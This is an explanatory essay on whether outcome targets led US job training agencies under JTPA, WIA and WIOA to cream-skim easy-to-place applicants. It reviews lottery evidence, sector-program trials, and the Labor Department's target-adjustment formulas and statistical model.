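Corpus Christi was the only site in the National JTPA Study that collected good data on its applicants. This let *What Do Bureaucrats Do?* examine everyone who applied there over two years, rather than compare trainees with people who had never heard of the program. Caseworkers there favored the applicants with the poorest prospects. The paper also used the lottery data to test whether they favored the applicants who stood to gain most, and found only weak evidence that they did.

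The Corpus Christi agency was only one of 620 in the program, but one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that outcome targets always lead to cream-skimming. Cream-skimming should also have been easy there. Unemployment in Corpus Christi averaged 10 percent in the late 1980s, the highest of the four sites, so on Cragg's reasoning the agency should have had plenty of experienced people to choose from.

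But there is little reason to think that Corpus Christi was typical. The study's 16 sites were not a random sample of agencies, and an office that kept careful records of its applicants may have differed from others in other ways. Local politics also seems to have affected enrollment. Three of the four sites that Heckman and Smith examined gave the largest local racial or ethnic group less than its share of places, perhaps because politicians were seeking other groups' votes.

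The use of contractors is a further reason for caution, because the Corpus Christi study has no evidence about what they did. Many agencies let outside organizations choose the trainees, and Cragg reports that 78 percent of agencies used performance-based contracts. Most of these contracts tied at least a quarter of the payment to results. Unlike a caseworker on a public salary, a contractor could lose money by enrolling someone out of sympathy for a hard case.

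### Why weak selection does not mean a weak incentive

None of these studies found agencies enrolling only the best applicants and turning the rest away. JTPA trainees were easier to place in jobs than the eligible population as a whole, but much of that difference arose before staff met any applicants. In some states, stricter reward rules were associated with a modest shift toward experienced applicants. In at least one agency, staff tended to favor the weakest applicants.

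The targets may still have affected admissions. In the earlier example, an agency has 100 places, and its applicants are either type A, who are easy to place, or type B, who gain more from training. Suppose that 59 of every 100 applicants are type A, and that the caseworkers would like to give every place to type B. A 70 percent target leads them to admit 59 of type A and 41 of type B. A researcher who compared the trainees with the applicants would find no selection, because both groups are 59 percent type A, even though the target moved 59 places from type B to type A.

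*What Do Bureaucrats Do?* suggests that the targets in Corpus Christi may have worked against caseworkers' sympathy for weaker applicants. Without targets, the agency might have chosen even weaker applicants. But the data come from a single agency under a single set of rules, so they cannot show how much the targets changed whom it enrolled.

Adjusted targets could also have hidden the incentive's effect. Every state with a site in the National JTPA Study used the Labor Department's formula, which lowered an agency's target if it enrolled people who were harder to place. If the formula worked as intended, an agency gained little by choosing people by the traits it covered, and Heckman and Smith had data on many of the same traits. Staff could still have chosen people for their confidence or appearance, which the formula didn't cover and the researchers couldn't observe. Economists later got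 a cleaner test when the Labor Department changed the weights in the formula.

Agencies could also meet their targets by waiting to enroll people until they had found jobs. An agency that could do this had less need to be selective at the start, so comparing the schooling or income of its trainees with that of its applicants might show nothing unusual.

JTPA's small rewards left staff considerable freedom to follow their own views about whom to help. A private provider that earns most of its income from placements has less freedom, and its staff may not share the caseworkers' concern for the neediest. The mild selection under JTPA is therefore a poor guide to whom such a provider would enroll.

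## What selection did to the program's effect

JTPA agencies seem to have only mildly favored applicants who were easy to place. Whether that wasted public money or only changed who benefited depends on which people gained most from the training.

### A lottery for training places

The best evidence on how selection changed the program's effect comes from the National JTPA Study. Staff at its 16 agencies chose applicants in the usual way, and a lottery then gave some of the accepted people access to the program and kept the rest out for 18 months. Since only chance separated the two groups, the losers' average earnings are a good estimate of what the winners would have earned without access. Interviewers reached 83 percent of both groups about 18 months after the lottery and 77 percent of a random subsample at about 30 months, with little difference between winners and losers.

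Many winners never took up their places: 41 percent of the men and 37 percent of the women did not enroll. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, allow for this by dividing the difference between winners and losers by the share of winners who enrolled. If the winners in some group earned $600 more than the losers on average, and 60 percent of them enrolled, the gain per enrolled person would be $1,000. (The calculation assumes that winning did nothing for the people who stayed away.)

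Even a lottery gives only the average impact on a group, not on any one person. Heckman and colleagues tried two ways to overcome this limitation.

### Gains from the bottom to the top of the earnings scale

In the first, they ranked the winners and the losers separately by their earnings over the 18 months after the lottery, then compared people at the same rank. For example, they compared the middle woman among the winners with the middle woman among the losers and counted the difference in their earnings as the impact on a woman in the middle.

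For women, the difference was zero up to about the 20th percentile, because roughly a fifth of each group earned nothing in those 18 months. It stayed close to $800 from there to the 90th percentile and rose in the top tenth. For men, the difference was fairly flat from the 10th percentile to the 50th, then dipped and rose again, with wide margins of error throughout.

This is close to the case in which training adds the same amount for everyone. An agency that admitted a woman headed for the 80th percentile of earnings instead of one headed for the 30th would have lost almost no total impact. If it could have avoided the women who would earn nothing with or without training, it would have raised its total impact.

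The comparison works only if training leaves people's ranking unchanged, which is a strong assumption. Suppose one applicant would earn nothing without training and $20,000 with it, while another would earn $10,000 either way. A comparison by rank matches $0 with $10,000 and $10,000 with $20,000, so it gives each applicant a gain of $10,000, although the first gained $20,000 and the second gained nothing. A flat line could therefore appear even if the program helps only the people whom cream-skimming excludes. Such drastic reshuffling is unlikely in JTPA, where people seem to have differed much more in what they would have earned without training than in their gains, but far smaller differences in gains would matter when the average gain is only $800.

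### Which groups gained

In the second method, which avoids that assumption, Heckman and colleagues compared winners with losers within groups defined before the lottery, such as high school graduates or women on welfare. The schooling groups are the most interesting because Tennessee's agencies had enrolled relatively few dropouts.

| Highest grade completed | Women's gain over 18 months (standard error) | Men's gain over 18 months (standard error) |
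|---|---|---|
| Below 10th | $1,029 ($643) | $680 ($1,194) |
| 10th or 11th | $1,341 ($592) | −$65 ($1,021) |
| 12th | $460 ($470) | $1,438 ($794) |
| Beyond 12th | $971 ($817) | −$92 ($1,238) |

The standard error measures how far luck could have moved an estimate, and researchers normally don't rule out luck unless a gain is at least about twice its standard error. Only one of the eight gains meets this threshold, the gain for women who left school after 10th or 11th grade. Female dropouts may have gained more than female graduates, and male dropouts less than male graduates, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

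A few other characteristics gave clearer results. Women on family welfare gained about $3,600 over 30 months, while other women lost about $900. Welfare recipients were harder to place, so an agency that avoided them would have reduced its impact. Men who already had a job at the time of the lottery gained about $2,800 over 18 months, unemployed men gained about $700, and men who were neither working nor looking for work lost about $2,200. By contrast, then, an agency that picked the men with the best prospects would have raised its impact.

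Neither result deserves much weight. Heckman and colleagues ran 16 such tests for each sex. Only one of the men's tests passed the usual 5 percent threshold, about what chance alone would produce. Four of the women's did, but two of those concerned how recently the women had worked, and those estimates have no sensible pattern. Women who had last worked three to five months earlier appear to have lost nearly $7,700 over 30 months, while those who had last worked nine to eleven months earlier appear to have gained $5,200. The 30-month sample was less than a quarter the size of the 18-month one, so its estimates are less precise. Heckman and colleagues conclude that they did not know which groups gained most, and that the caseworkers probably didn't either.

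### Did good scores go with large impacts?

An agency's targets would still have been useful if groups that scored well on them also gained a lot from the program. Heckman and colleagues tested this with 43 groups defined by race, age, schooling, marital status, recent work, welfare, food stamps and training agency. For each group, they used the lottery to calculate the program's impact, averaged the results on one of JTPA's measures, and then fitted a line through the 43 points.

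Among men, a $1 higher average hourly wage on the day of exit was associated with a group earnings gain that was $465 larger, on average, over the 18 months after the lottery. The standard error was $395, so the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from about −$300 to about $1,250. Exit wages accounted for only 3% of the variation in gains (an R-squared of 0.03), so an official could have learned almost nothing from them about which groups the program had helped. Over 30 months, a $1 higher exit wage was associated with a gain $1,406 smaller for men. For women, the gain was $578 smaller over 18 months and $1,730 smaller over 30.

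There were 32 such lines, covering two sexes, four measures, and gains in earnings and in employment over the two periods. For women, 15 of the 16 slopes were negative. Only one of the 32 slopes was significant at the 5 percent level, and it was one of those 15: groups of women with higher exit wages gained less employment over 18 months. The best result for JTPA's measures was for men's employment 13 weeks after exit. A group with an employment rate 10 percentage points higher gained about $1,870 more over 30 months, but this narrowly missed significance.

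No measure in these data reliably predicted the program's impact on a group, but the figures do not establish that the measures pointed agencies the wrong way. Each group's impact is a rough estimate, so even a perfect measure would have accounted for only part of the variation. The 43 groups also overlap, since most people belonged to eight of them. The line usually fitted worse when Heckman and colleagues used results from 13 weeks after exit instead of the day of exit, although the Labor Department moved all its measures to the 13-week mark after 1992.

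Heckman and colleagues review six earlier studies, four of which agree with theirs. In one of the four, John Burghardt and Peter Schochet (2001) studied whole training centers in Job Corps, an intensive federal program for disadvantaged young people. They compared centers that had ranked in the top third nationally for three years running with centers that had ranked in the bottom third for just as long, which is closer to how a funder uses a ranking. Trainees at the top centers did not gain systematically more, so the ranking did not show which centers had more impact.

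The most favorable study, from 1988, covered the program that trained welfare recipients as home health aides. All its short-run measures of jobs and earnings rose and fell with impact. But everyone in the program had a similar background, took the same course and prepared for the same job, so a strong applicant's results were less likely to be mistaken for the effect of good teaching. The course also probably led few people into further study, and studying would have lowered their early earnings.

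### An objection about fairness

In the 2002 version of this analysis, Heckman and colleagues concluded that "opposition to cream skimming must come on equity grounds." On their evidence, JTPA's selection made the program neither much more nor much less effective, so the objection is that it gave places to people who needed them less. They also point out that concentrating on hard-to-serve applicants would have reduced total impact only slightly. If so, a target that steers agencies away from the neediest is unfair and does little to make the program more effective.

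The groups that caseworkers could have recognized as needy, such as women on welfare, did not clearly gain less from training than others. Training did nothing for the women with no earnings, but the percentiles rank people by what they earned afterward, which caseworkers could not have seen at admission.

One stronger reason to doubt that selection is harmless in general is cost. These figures are all gains before costs, so they show that selection is harmless only if each trainee costs about the same. If dropouts need months of basic schooling before they can start a course, an agency that prefers graduates may get more impact per dollar even when both groups gain the same amount. If graduates choose longer and more expensive courses, the agency may get less.

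The lottery also came late in the process. At Corpus Christi, only about a third of applicants reached it, so the study does not measure how much the other two thirds would have gained. If agencies had already turned away the people who would have gained most, the remaining groups could look alike.

Targets may also have changed what trainees received. In an example from Heckman and colleagues, classroom training adds 100 for group A and 30 for group B, while job-search help adds 40 for each but produces better short-run results. Without a target, an agency would send A to the classroom and give B job-search help, for a total gain of 140. With a target, it would give everyone job-search help, for a total of 80. A researcher studying the program would then find equal scores and equal gains in the two groups and miss the loss of 60. If targets made staff work harder for everyone, these comparisons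 would not show that benefit either.

JTPA was also a small intervention. LaLonde (2003) reports in *Employment and Training Programs* that it spent about $3,000 per participant in 1997, and that relatively few people stayed in a vocational course long enough to earn a credential. Many received only help with their job search, or a subsidized job with little formal training. When a program adds $800 to earnings over 18 months, choosing the wrong trainee cannot waste much, but it could waste far more in a course that adds several thousand dollars a year for the people it suits. The lottery covered the act's main program for poor adults, not the separate one for displaced workers, for whom LaLonde calls the evidence on training unclear.

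### Programs that screen hard and raise earnings

Some more recent programs select applicants much more openly than JTPA did, and have much larger impacts. In sector-based training, a provider, usually a community organization, prepares low-income people for jobs in one local industry that is hiring and pays well. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four lottery trials of such programs, with 6,465 participants in total. One of them, WorkAdvance, tested a common model at four providers in New York, Tulsa and northeast Ohio. One of those providers, Per Scholas, teaches information technology in the Bronx and had also taken part in an earlier trial.

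| Program | Training | Earnings gain in year 2 | Latest gain measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance, all four providers | Several industries, a few weeks to about seven months | 14% | 12% in year 6 |
| Per Scholas, within WorkAdvance | Information technology, 15 weeks | 26% | 14% in year 7 |
| Year Up | Technology and business for ages 18 to 24, one year | 39% | 34% in year 5 |
| Project QUEST | Health care in San Antonio, one to three years | None, most still in class | 15% in year 11 |

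The year 7 figure comes from MDRC, which ran the WorkAdvance trial. Arnold Ventures' *Long-Term 9- and 11-Year Earnings Impacts in the Project QUEST Randomized Trial* puts the last gain at $4,616 a year. *Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers*, a review updated in November 2025, puts that program's gain at about 15 percent over ten years. Both Per Scholas trials took place in the Bronx, however, and a trial at its sites elsewhere is still running.

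Tessler, Bangser and colleagues (2014) report in *Meeting the Needs of Workers and Employers* that only one in five applicants to the WorkAdvance providers were eligible and qualified. Depending on the provider, applicants had to read and do math at a 6th- to 10th-grade level, pass a drug test, or hold a high school diploma. They also had to attend interviews and information sessions, which screened out less motivated people. Staff rejected relatively few applicants on their own judgment. Most of those who did not enroll withdrew or scored too low on the required test.

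Many of the people who got through selection were still disadvantaged. Over half had some college education, but only one in five had a job when they entered the study, more than a third had been out of work for at least seven months, and a quarter had a criminal conviction.

Screening cannot have produced the gains directly, because the lottery took place after it. Winners and losers had passed the same tests, so the difference in their later earnings is an impact of the program. Screening could still have helped the program work. Katz and colleagues suggest that employers who would normally ignore applicants without a degree may consider them if a trusted organization has checked their skills and motivation. In that case, part of the program's effect would come from vouching for its participants.

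WorkAdvance offers some evidence that the training mattered too. Providers in Tulsa and Ohio first planned to place about half of their participants straight into jobs and train the rest, but this worked poorly, so they moved almost everyone to training first. The estimated gains were larger for people who entered later, but the difference could be chance, and the providers were also gaining experience over the same period. The types of jobs people got are clearer evidence. WorkAdvance raised the share working in the target industry from 21 to 45 percent. But it had little effect on earnings at St. Nick's Alliance in Brooklyn, even though St. Nick's screened applicants like the other providers did. It trained them for pest control and environmental cleanup, which paid no better than the jobs they would otherwise have found.

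Sector-based programs do not guarantee higher earnings. Katz and colleagues cite three later programs for health care jobs that had no detectable effect on earnings within three years. Participants in these programs received little more training than the people who lost the admission lottery, and seem to have trained for lower-paid work.

### When a screen is a sound match

J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials, lists screening for basic skills among the features of effective training programs. The programs that worked did screen applicants, but this does not show that they would have done worse without screening. Katz and colleagues leave that question open, because nobody who failed a screen entered the lotteries.

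In principle, screening applicants is sound matching rather than cream-skimming if it selects people by how much the course will help them.

| Applicant | Chance of a technology job without the course | Chance with the course | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced technician between jobs | 85% | 87% | 2 points |
| Shop worker who reads well | 30% | 65% | 35 points |
| Shop worker who reads at a 4th-grade level | 5% | 8% | 3 points |

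A provider that wants the largest impact would take the good reader, send the weaker reader to a literacy class, and tell the technician to apply for jobs. A provider paid a fee for each placement would also turn away the weaker reader, so a minimum reading score isn't evidence of a provider's motives. But the fee-paid provider would choose the technician first, so the two differ in whether they turn away people who are too qualified.

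WorkAdvance's designers asked providers to find people who could finish the course and appeal to employers but were not so qualified that they had nothing to gain. The program admitted only adults who earned less than $15 an hour and had a family income below twice the federal poverty level. Per Scholas likewise screens out people who could easily find a job without its help. An outcome target gives providers good reason to drop rules like these.

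An income limit is a crude way to screen out people who would do well without the program. A technician who lost her job last month might have almost no income and pass easily, so the limit would exclude fewer such people from a program for displaced workers than from one for the working poor.

A minimum score can also be too high. Requiring a 10th-grade reading level is reasonable if people who read at an 8th-grade level could not follow the course, or if no employer would hire them after it. It is cream-skimming if they would gain as much as anyone but the provider excludes them because fewer of them would end up with jobs. A provider could test whether they would gain as much by running a lottery among applicants just below the cutoff, which none of the four trials did.

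## Adjusting targets for who is enrolled: JTPA, WIA and WIOA

Few funders will run a lottery at every provider, but they all can lower the target for agencies that enroll hard-to-place people. The Labor Department did this by formula under JTPA. Congress replaced the formula with negotiation under WIA, and WIOA uses both.

### The JTPA formula

For each performance measure, the department published a baseline and a list of characteristics, each with a weight. As Courty, Kim and Marschke (2008) explain in *Curbing cream-skimming*, an agency's target was

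target = baseline − the sum of (weight × share of trainees with the characteristic)

The baseline for the employment rate 13 weeks after exit was 86 percent in program years 1992 and 1993, which ran from July to June. The weight for people without a high school diploma was 0.184, so an agency that enrolled only such people had a target 18.4 points lower than an otherwise identical agency that enrolled none. The table shows how many points each characteristic took off the target if every trainee had it.

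| | 1992–93 | 1994–95 | 1996–97 | 1998–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (percent employed) | 86 | 88 | 88 | 77 |
| No high school diploma | 18.4 | 8.4 | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| Long-term welfare recipient | 15.1 | 23.4 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Neither working nor looking for work | 12.2 | 11.3 | 10.3 | 10.8 |
| Unemployed 15 weeks or more | 11.1 | 10.3 | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| Female | 7.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Black | 6.4 | 8.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

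The reductions were large and cumulative. In program year 1993, agencies' targets ranged from 37 to 74 percent depending on whom they had enrolled. An agency whose trainees all had every characteristic on that year's list would have had a target below zero, which it could have met without placing anyone.

The department calculated the weights by regression, estimating, for example, how much less often dropouts had jobs than otherwise similar trainees. It recalculated them every two years, using the previous two years' results from agencies across the country. States could decide whether to use the formula. Of the 33 that told Courty and colleagues their choice, 29 used it.

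### A fair target for types A and B

In the running example, 84 percent of type A trainees and 50 percent of type B trainees find work after training. A formula of the JTPA kind would therefore have a baseline of 84 and a weight of 0.34 for type B. The target would be 84 percent for an agency that enrolled only type A, 70 percent for one that enrolled 59 of type A and 41 of type B, and 50 percent for one that enrolled only type B. Each target equals the placement rate the agency should expect if its teaching is average. The agency can no longer improve its chances of meeting its target by swapping one type for the other, so it has to teach better.

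This makes the agency indifferent between the two types, although type B gains more from training. To make the agency prefer type B, the funder would have to set each type's target at the percentage of that type who would find work without training, which is 80 for type A and 35 for type B. That means a baseline of 80 and a weight of 0.45. The margin by which an agency beat its target would then equal the jobs it had added. The department could not have calculated these weights from its own records, which held only the results of people who had been through the program.

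A wrong weight distorts admissions too. If the weight for type B were 0.20, an agency that enrolled only type B would have a target of 64 percent and should expect to miss it by 14 points. If the weight were 0.50, its target would be 34 percent. It could enroll only type B, teach them nothing and still expect to meet the target, since 35 percent would find work anyway.

### Selection inside a group

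Even a correct weight adjusts only for what the agency records on a form. Suppose that half of type B are confident in interviews and half are not, and that staff can easily tell them apart. After training, 65 percent of the confident half and 35 percent of the other half find work, an average of 50 percent. Without training, 55 percent of the confident half and 15 percent of the other half would find work, so training adds 10 jobs per 100 people in the confident half and 20 per 100 in the other.

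| Who gets the 100 places | Target | Trainees who find work | Margin | Jobs the training adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 type A | 84 | 84 | 0 | 4 |
| 100 type B, both halves equally | 50 | 50 | 0 | 15 |
| 100 stronger type B | 50 | 65 | +15 | 10 |
| 100 weaker type B | 50 | 35 | −15 | 20 |
| 100 stronger type B, in a course that teaches nothing | 50 | 55 | +5 | 0 |

The formula has done some good, because an agency that used to fill its places with type A will now fill them with stronger type B trainees, and its training will add 10 jobs instead of 4. But the agency will avoid the people who would gain most, and it can again meet its target with a useless course.

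The problem can also get worse over time. If every agency takes only the stronger half, type B trainees will find work 65 percent of the time in the department's next regression, and the weight will fall from 0.34 to 0.19. An agency that still admits both halves equally will then have a target of 65 percent and miss it by 15 points. Courty and colleagues cite a 1988 study in which Burt Barnow and Jill Constantine noticed that JTPA's weights were shrinking and attributed this to agencies getting better at choosing people by traits outside the formula.

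The fall in the weight for dropouts, from 18.4 points to 6.6, fits that explanation, but it may also reflect overlap between the characteristics, since adding one to the list can shrink the weight on another. The weight for long-term welfare recipients dropped from 23.4 points to 2.5 in the same year that the department added a separate weight of 5.4 points for anyone on cash welfare. Courty and colleagues think much of the movement in the weights was arbitrary in this way.

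### Agencies followed the weights

Arbitrary changes in the weights help researchers separate staff choices from applicants' choices. When the department cuts the weight for dropouts, staff gain less from enrolling them, but dropouts have no new reason to stay away. If fewer dropouts then enroll, staff choices are the likely reason.

Courty, Kim and Marschke (2011) report that agencies enrolled more people from groups whose weights rose, but that the people they added were weaker members of those groups. The detailed figures here come from the 2008 working paper version, which covers 682,515 adults who left JTPA in program years 1993 to 1998, at 463 agencies in the 29 states that used the formula. The department changed the weights three times in that period. The economists grouped trainees by combinations of 13 characteristics, such as black women without a diploma who had been unemployed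 for at least 15 weeks. They checked whether a group's share of an agency's trainees rose when its weight rose relative to other groups' weights.

When a group's weight was 13 points higher (one standard deviation), its share of an agency's trainees was about 0.1 percentage points higher, compared with an average group share of 0.3 percent. As an illustration, Courty and colleagues calculate that raising the weight for women by 13 points relative to the average would raise women's share of trainees by 14.7 points.

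That is an illustration and not something that happened. The weight for women was never above 7.2 points and never moved by more than 1.6 at once. Nor do the raw figures suggest large shifts. Dropouts made up 21.1 percent of the people leaving JTPA in 1993 and 20.5 percent in 1998, although their weight had fallen by almost two thirds. (Most other weights fell as well, so dropouts lost less ground than that suggests.)

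A 13-point rise in a group's weight was associated with a fall of about 2 points in its placement rate relative to other groups. Courty and colleagues infer that agencies had been selecting the most promising members of each group first, and took weaker ones when the higher weight gave them a reason to enroll more. That is plausible, but the same pattern could arise without any selection. If jobs for a particular group were becoming scarcer year after year, its low placement rate would raise its weight in the next regression, and its placement rate would then keep falling.

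Courty and colleagues also argue that selection inside groups was a minor problem compared with selection between them. They compare the 2-point fall with the standard deviation of placement rates across groups, which is 43 points. But the groups averaged fewer than two people whose later employment was known. A group of one has a placement rate of either 0 or 100%, so chance alone would produce most of that variation.

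The results also depend on welfare recipients, who made up about 40 percent of the sample. Without them, the estimated effect on enrollment falls by a third and neither result is distinguishable from zero. One reason is that the sample is smaller. Another may be that Congress overhauled welfare in 1996 and the rolls shrank, just as the department cut the weight for long-term recipients. The share of people leaving JTPA who were on cash welfare fell from 43 percent in 1994 to 32 percent in 1998. Some of that decline could look like a response to the weights even if staff had ignored them.

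Still, the study makes it likely that staff paid attention to the formula. This was not obvious beforehand, because the rewards were small and the ten characteristics on the 1993 list for the employment rate produced 1,024 possible combinations. But staff did not need to work out each combination's effect on the target. They only needed to know that, for example, enrolling dropouts lowered it.

### Negotiated targets under WIA

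WIA replaced the formula with negotiation. Each state negotiated its targets with the Labor Department, then negotiated local targets with each of its local areas. The law required negotiators to allow for economic conditions, the characteristics of participants and the services on offer. They started from past results, but no formula recalculated the targets at the end of the year to reflect who had actually enrolled.

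When a target is based on past results, an agency can miss or meet it just by changing whom it enrolls. Suppose an agency agrees to a target of 70 percent because it usually enrolls 59 type A and 41 type B trainees. If it then enrolls 40 type A and 60 type B, it should expect to place about 64 percent and will probably miss the target. If it enrolls more of type A instead, it will meet the target easily.

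State officials soon reported this kind of pressure. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, published an early review of the new measures, *Workforce Investment Act* (2002). It surveyed administrators in all 50 states and visited five of the states. Many officials thought the targets were too high because the negotiators had little data and had not allowed enough for local economies or the people served. They said this might lead local staff to concentrate services on the people most likely to succeed.

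For displaced workers, WIA measured how much of the old wage the new job replaced. GAO gave the example that staff might serve only people who could expect to match their previous earnings. If a machinist who used to earn $30 an hour and a cashier who used to earn $12 both find jobs at $15, the new job replaces 50 percent of the machinist's old wage and 125 percent of the cashier's. An agency worried about meeting its target would prefer to enroll the cashier, although the machinist has lost far more.

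Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Performance Standards and the Potential to Improve Government Performance*, quote GAO's conclusion that meeting targets "may be the driving factor in deciding who receives WIA-funded services" and treat it as confirmation that agencies were still gaming the system. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because GAO was reporting what officials believed. It did not count the people agencies turned away or compare them with those they enrolled.

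*The Workforce Investment Act* (Besharov and Cottingham, 2011) summarizes a study of eight states in 2003 to 2005 by Christopher King and Burt Barnow. State and local staff thought JTPA's system had worked better, and they saw the new targets as arbitrary numbers that made no allowance for serving distressed areas. Another chapter in the book describes a widespread concern that unadjusted targets discouraged career centers from helping people who seemed unlikely to get and keep a job.

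WIA also let agencies influence whose outcomes counted, because states and local areas differed on when they registered people who used more than self-service. GAO reported in 2004 that the results covered a small portion of the job seekers who had received services, and Besharov and Cottingham put the figure at about 5 percent of the people who walked into a center. Some JTPA agencies had enrolled people only after finding them a job. WIA's loose registration rules would have allowed the same practice, though GAO's figures do not show how often it happened.

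GAO urged the department to postpone penalties and to speed up work on its criteria for renegotiating targets, and the department agreed. By the end of the decade, it was again using a regression model to set national goals.

### What WIOA measures

WIOA has six main measures of performance. For adults and displaced workers, they are:

- **Employment in the second quarter after exit:** the share of participants with an unsubsidized job.
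- **Employment in the fourth quarter after exit:** the same share, six months later.
- **Median earnings in the second quarter after exit:** this counts only people who have a job.
- **Credentials:** the share of people in education or training who earn a recognized credential by a year after exit. A high school diploma counts only if the person is also working or studying further within that year.
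- **Skill gains:** the share of people in education or training who make documented progress during the year, such as passing an exam or getting a satisfactory progress report.
- **Staying with an employer:** the share of people working in the second quarter who still work for the same employer in the fourth.

The exit date is the last day on which a person received a service, and the agency can set it only after 90 days without another service. The federal regulation *Performance Accountability Under Title I of the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act* (eCFR, 2016) requires programs to count everyone who has met the entry requirements and receives more than self-service or general information. Programs therefore have less room to wait and see who finds a job before counting them.

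The measures still give agencies a reason to be selective about whom they enroll. An agency can raise its participants' median earnings by enrolling people who used to earn a lot. The median leaves out people without jobs, so participants who find no work lower both employment rates but not median earnings.

### How the model adjusts a state's target

The Labor Department now adjusts each state's targets with a regression it calls the statistical adjustment model. The version for program years 2024 and 2025 uses data from 2018 to 2022 (U.S. Department of Labor, 2024). Its variables include participants' age, sex, race, schooling, disability, work history and use of public benefits, along with each state's unemployment rate and mix of industries. The model also has a constant for each state, which captures lasting differences that the other variables miss.

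The U.S. Department of Labor's *Functional Example of the Approach for Using the Statistical Adjustment Model*, which accompanies guidance from January 2025, works through an imaginary state's target for skill gains:

1. Before the year begins, the model predicts that 45 percent of participants will make a skill gain. The state has proposed a target of 46 percent.
2. The state and its federal agency agree on a target of 47 percent. They consider the model's prediction, other states' targets, the need for continuous improvement and the government's long-term goals.
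3. After the year ends, the federal agency updates the model with newer data and runs it twice. With the participants and economy that it had assumed beforehand, the model now predicts 50 percent. With the actual participants and economy, it predicts 52.
4. The agency adds the difference of 2 points to the agreed target, which gives an adjusted target of 49 percent.
5. It divides the state's actual result, 52 percent, by the adjusted target, which gives a score of about 106 percent.

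In the example's second year, the economy improves. The agreed target is 48 percent, and the adjustment raises it by 6 points to 54 percent. Again, 52 percent of the state's participants achieve a skill gain, but the state now scores only about 96 percent.

The same steps work when the mix of enrollees changes. Suppose a state and the department agree on an employment target of 70 percent, assuming that 41 percent of trainees will be type B, but 61 percent are. If the model has the right weight for type B, it lowers the target by 6.8 points, to 63.2 percent. The state's expected placement rate falls by the same amount, so the state can serve harder-to-place people without lowering its score.

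The year-end adjustment accounts only for differences between the participants a state was expected to enroll and those it did enroll. Anything that stays the same from year to year cancels out, including the constant for each state. If a state's agencies have always preferred confident applicants, the adjustment does not correct for this. But the state's past results feed into the prediction used in the next negotiation, so its agreed target is likely to be high already. If a state starts selecting on traits the model leaves out, or starts teaching better, its scores will go up for a few years, until its targets rise to match.

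### Weights that point the wrong way

The weights only help if they are roughly right, and some of WIOA's look wrong. In the model for the adult program, a 10-point rise in the share of participants with a disability lowers the target for second-quarter employment by 2.2 points, and the same rise in the share on family welfare lowers it by 2.3 points. Both make sense, but a 10-point rise in the share with a criminal record *raises* the target by 0.7 points, and the share of long-term unemployed people makes almost no difference.

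In the displaced worker program, a 10-point rise in the share of homeless participants raises the employment target by about 5 points. This implies that homeless people are easier to place, which is implausible. The practical effect is probably tiny, because few displaced workers in the program are likely to be homeless.

Estimates like these probably arise because the model has more than 40 overlapping variables and is fitted to state averages. If the share of homeless participants rose in states where placements were improving for other reasons, the model would show homelessness as raising placements. Overlapping variables were also a problem for officials under JTPA. When they chose which characteristics to include, they tried to keep the weights positive, so that enrolling a priority group would lower the target.

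Earlier versions of the model consistently underpredicted participants' earnings because the model had no variable for rising wages in a state. The department added one for program year 2024, and predictions improved in its tests.

The model also uses prior earnings, but only for the median earnings target. This is an important safeguard for displaced workers, because enrolling people who used to earn more raises a state's earnings target and reduces what the state gains by choosing them. However, the model has no variable for the occupation a person lost, so it treats two displaced workers with the same degree and prior salary alike, even if one has far better prospects.

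### Scores and penalties

The department calculates a score for each measure in each program by dividing the actual result by the adjusted target. A state fails if any single score is below 50 percent. It also fails if a program's average across its measures, or a measure's average across programs, is below 90 percent.

This is a lenient test. With an adjusted employment target of 70 percent, a state fails on that score alone only if fewer than 35 percent of its participants have jobs. Strong results on one measure can also offset weak results on another. In one of the department's examples, an adult program scores 90.0 and 87.4 percent on the two employment measures and 84.1 on skill gains, but passes comfortably with an average of 100.6 because it scores 111.8 on earnings and 130.1 on credentials. A state could therefore make up for poor placements by steering people into courses with easy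 credentials, unless the model's prediction for credentials accounted for this.

After a first failure, a state gets technical assistance and must write an improvement plan. If it fails in the same way the next year, it loses 5 percent of the money its governor may set aside for statewide activities. That reserve is at most 15 percent of the state's grant under the act's main title, so the penalty is less than 1 percent of the grant. Under WIA, a state could lose up to 5 percent of the whole grant.

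The U.S. Department of Labor does not yet assess every measure. Its *Performance Results* lists the measures the department assesses for program year 2024, and its August 2026 notice, *Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) Core Program Performance Accountability Assessment*, lists those for 2025.

| Program | Assessed for 2024 | Assessed for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, displaced workers, youth, vocational rehabilitation | All measures except staying with an employer | The same |
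| Public employment service | Both employment rates and median earnings | The same |
| Adult education | Second-quarter employment and skill gains | These two, plus fourth-quarter employment and median earnings |

The department has delayed the remaining measures because it doesn't have enough data to make the model reliable. Adult education programs report yearly instead of quarterly, so their data accumulate slowly. The measure of staying with an employer got its current definition only in 2024, and the department wants at least two years of results before it sets targets.

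### Little evidence on who gets into WIOA programs

There is very little causal evidence on how these rules affect enrollment under WIOA. In the department's analysis for 2024, states' scores cluster more closely around 100 percent with the adjustment than without it, and fewer are extreme. This suggests that the model predicts outcomes reasonably well, but it does not show whether agencies admit different people because of the model.

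Findings from the earlier laws do not transfer easily to WIOA. The officials GAO interviewed were describing WIA's targets, which were set without a formula. JTPA had a formula, but it applied directly to the agency that chose the trainees, and that agency could win money by meeting its target. Under WIOA, the federal penalty falls on the state, whose officials do not interview applicants. The incentive may therefore be weaker, or it may still be strong locally because states pass the pressure on.

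Researchers could repeat the JTPA test because the department has revised its model with each two-year round of negotiations. These revisions change the value of enrolling a given group for reasons that have little to do with who applies. Researchers would need records of applicants as well as participants to see whom staff turned away.

### Local areas and providers

Each state must build its own version of the model for its local areas and use it to negotiate their targets and adjust them at the end of the year. It can use the model only for measures with at least two years of complete data. The state also decides what counts as failure. A local area that misses the same target three years running faces a reorganization, in which the governor can appoint a new board or stop the area from using providers with poor results. Local areas also need to perform well to keep their status as separate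 areas. These are more serious threats to a local board than the federal penalty is to a state. Governors can choose to pay bonuses for good performance.

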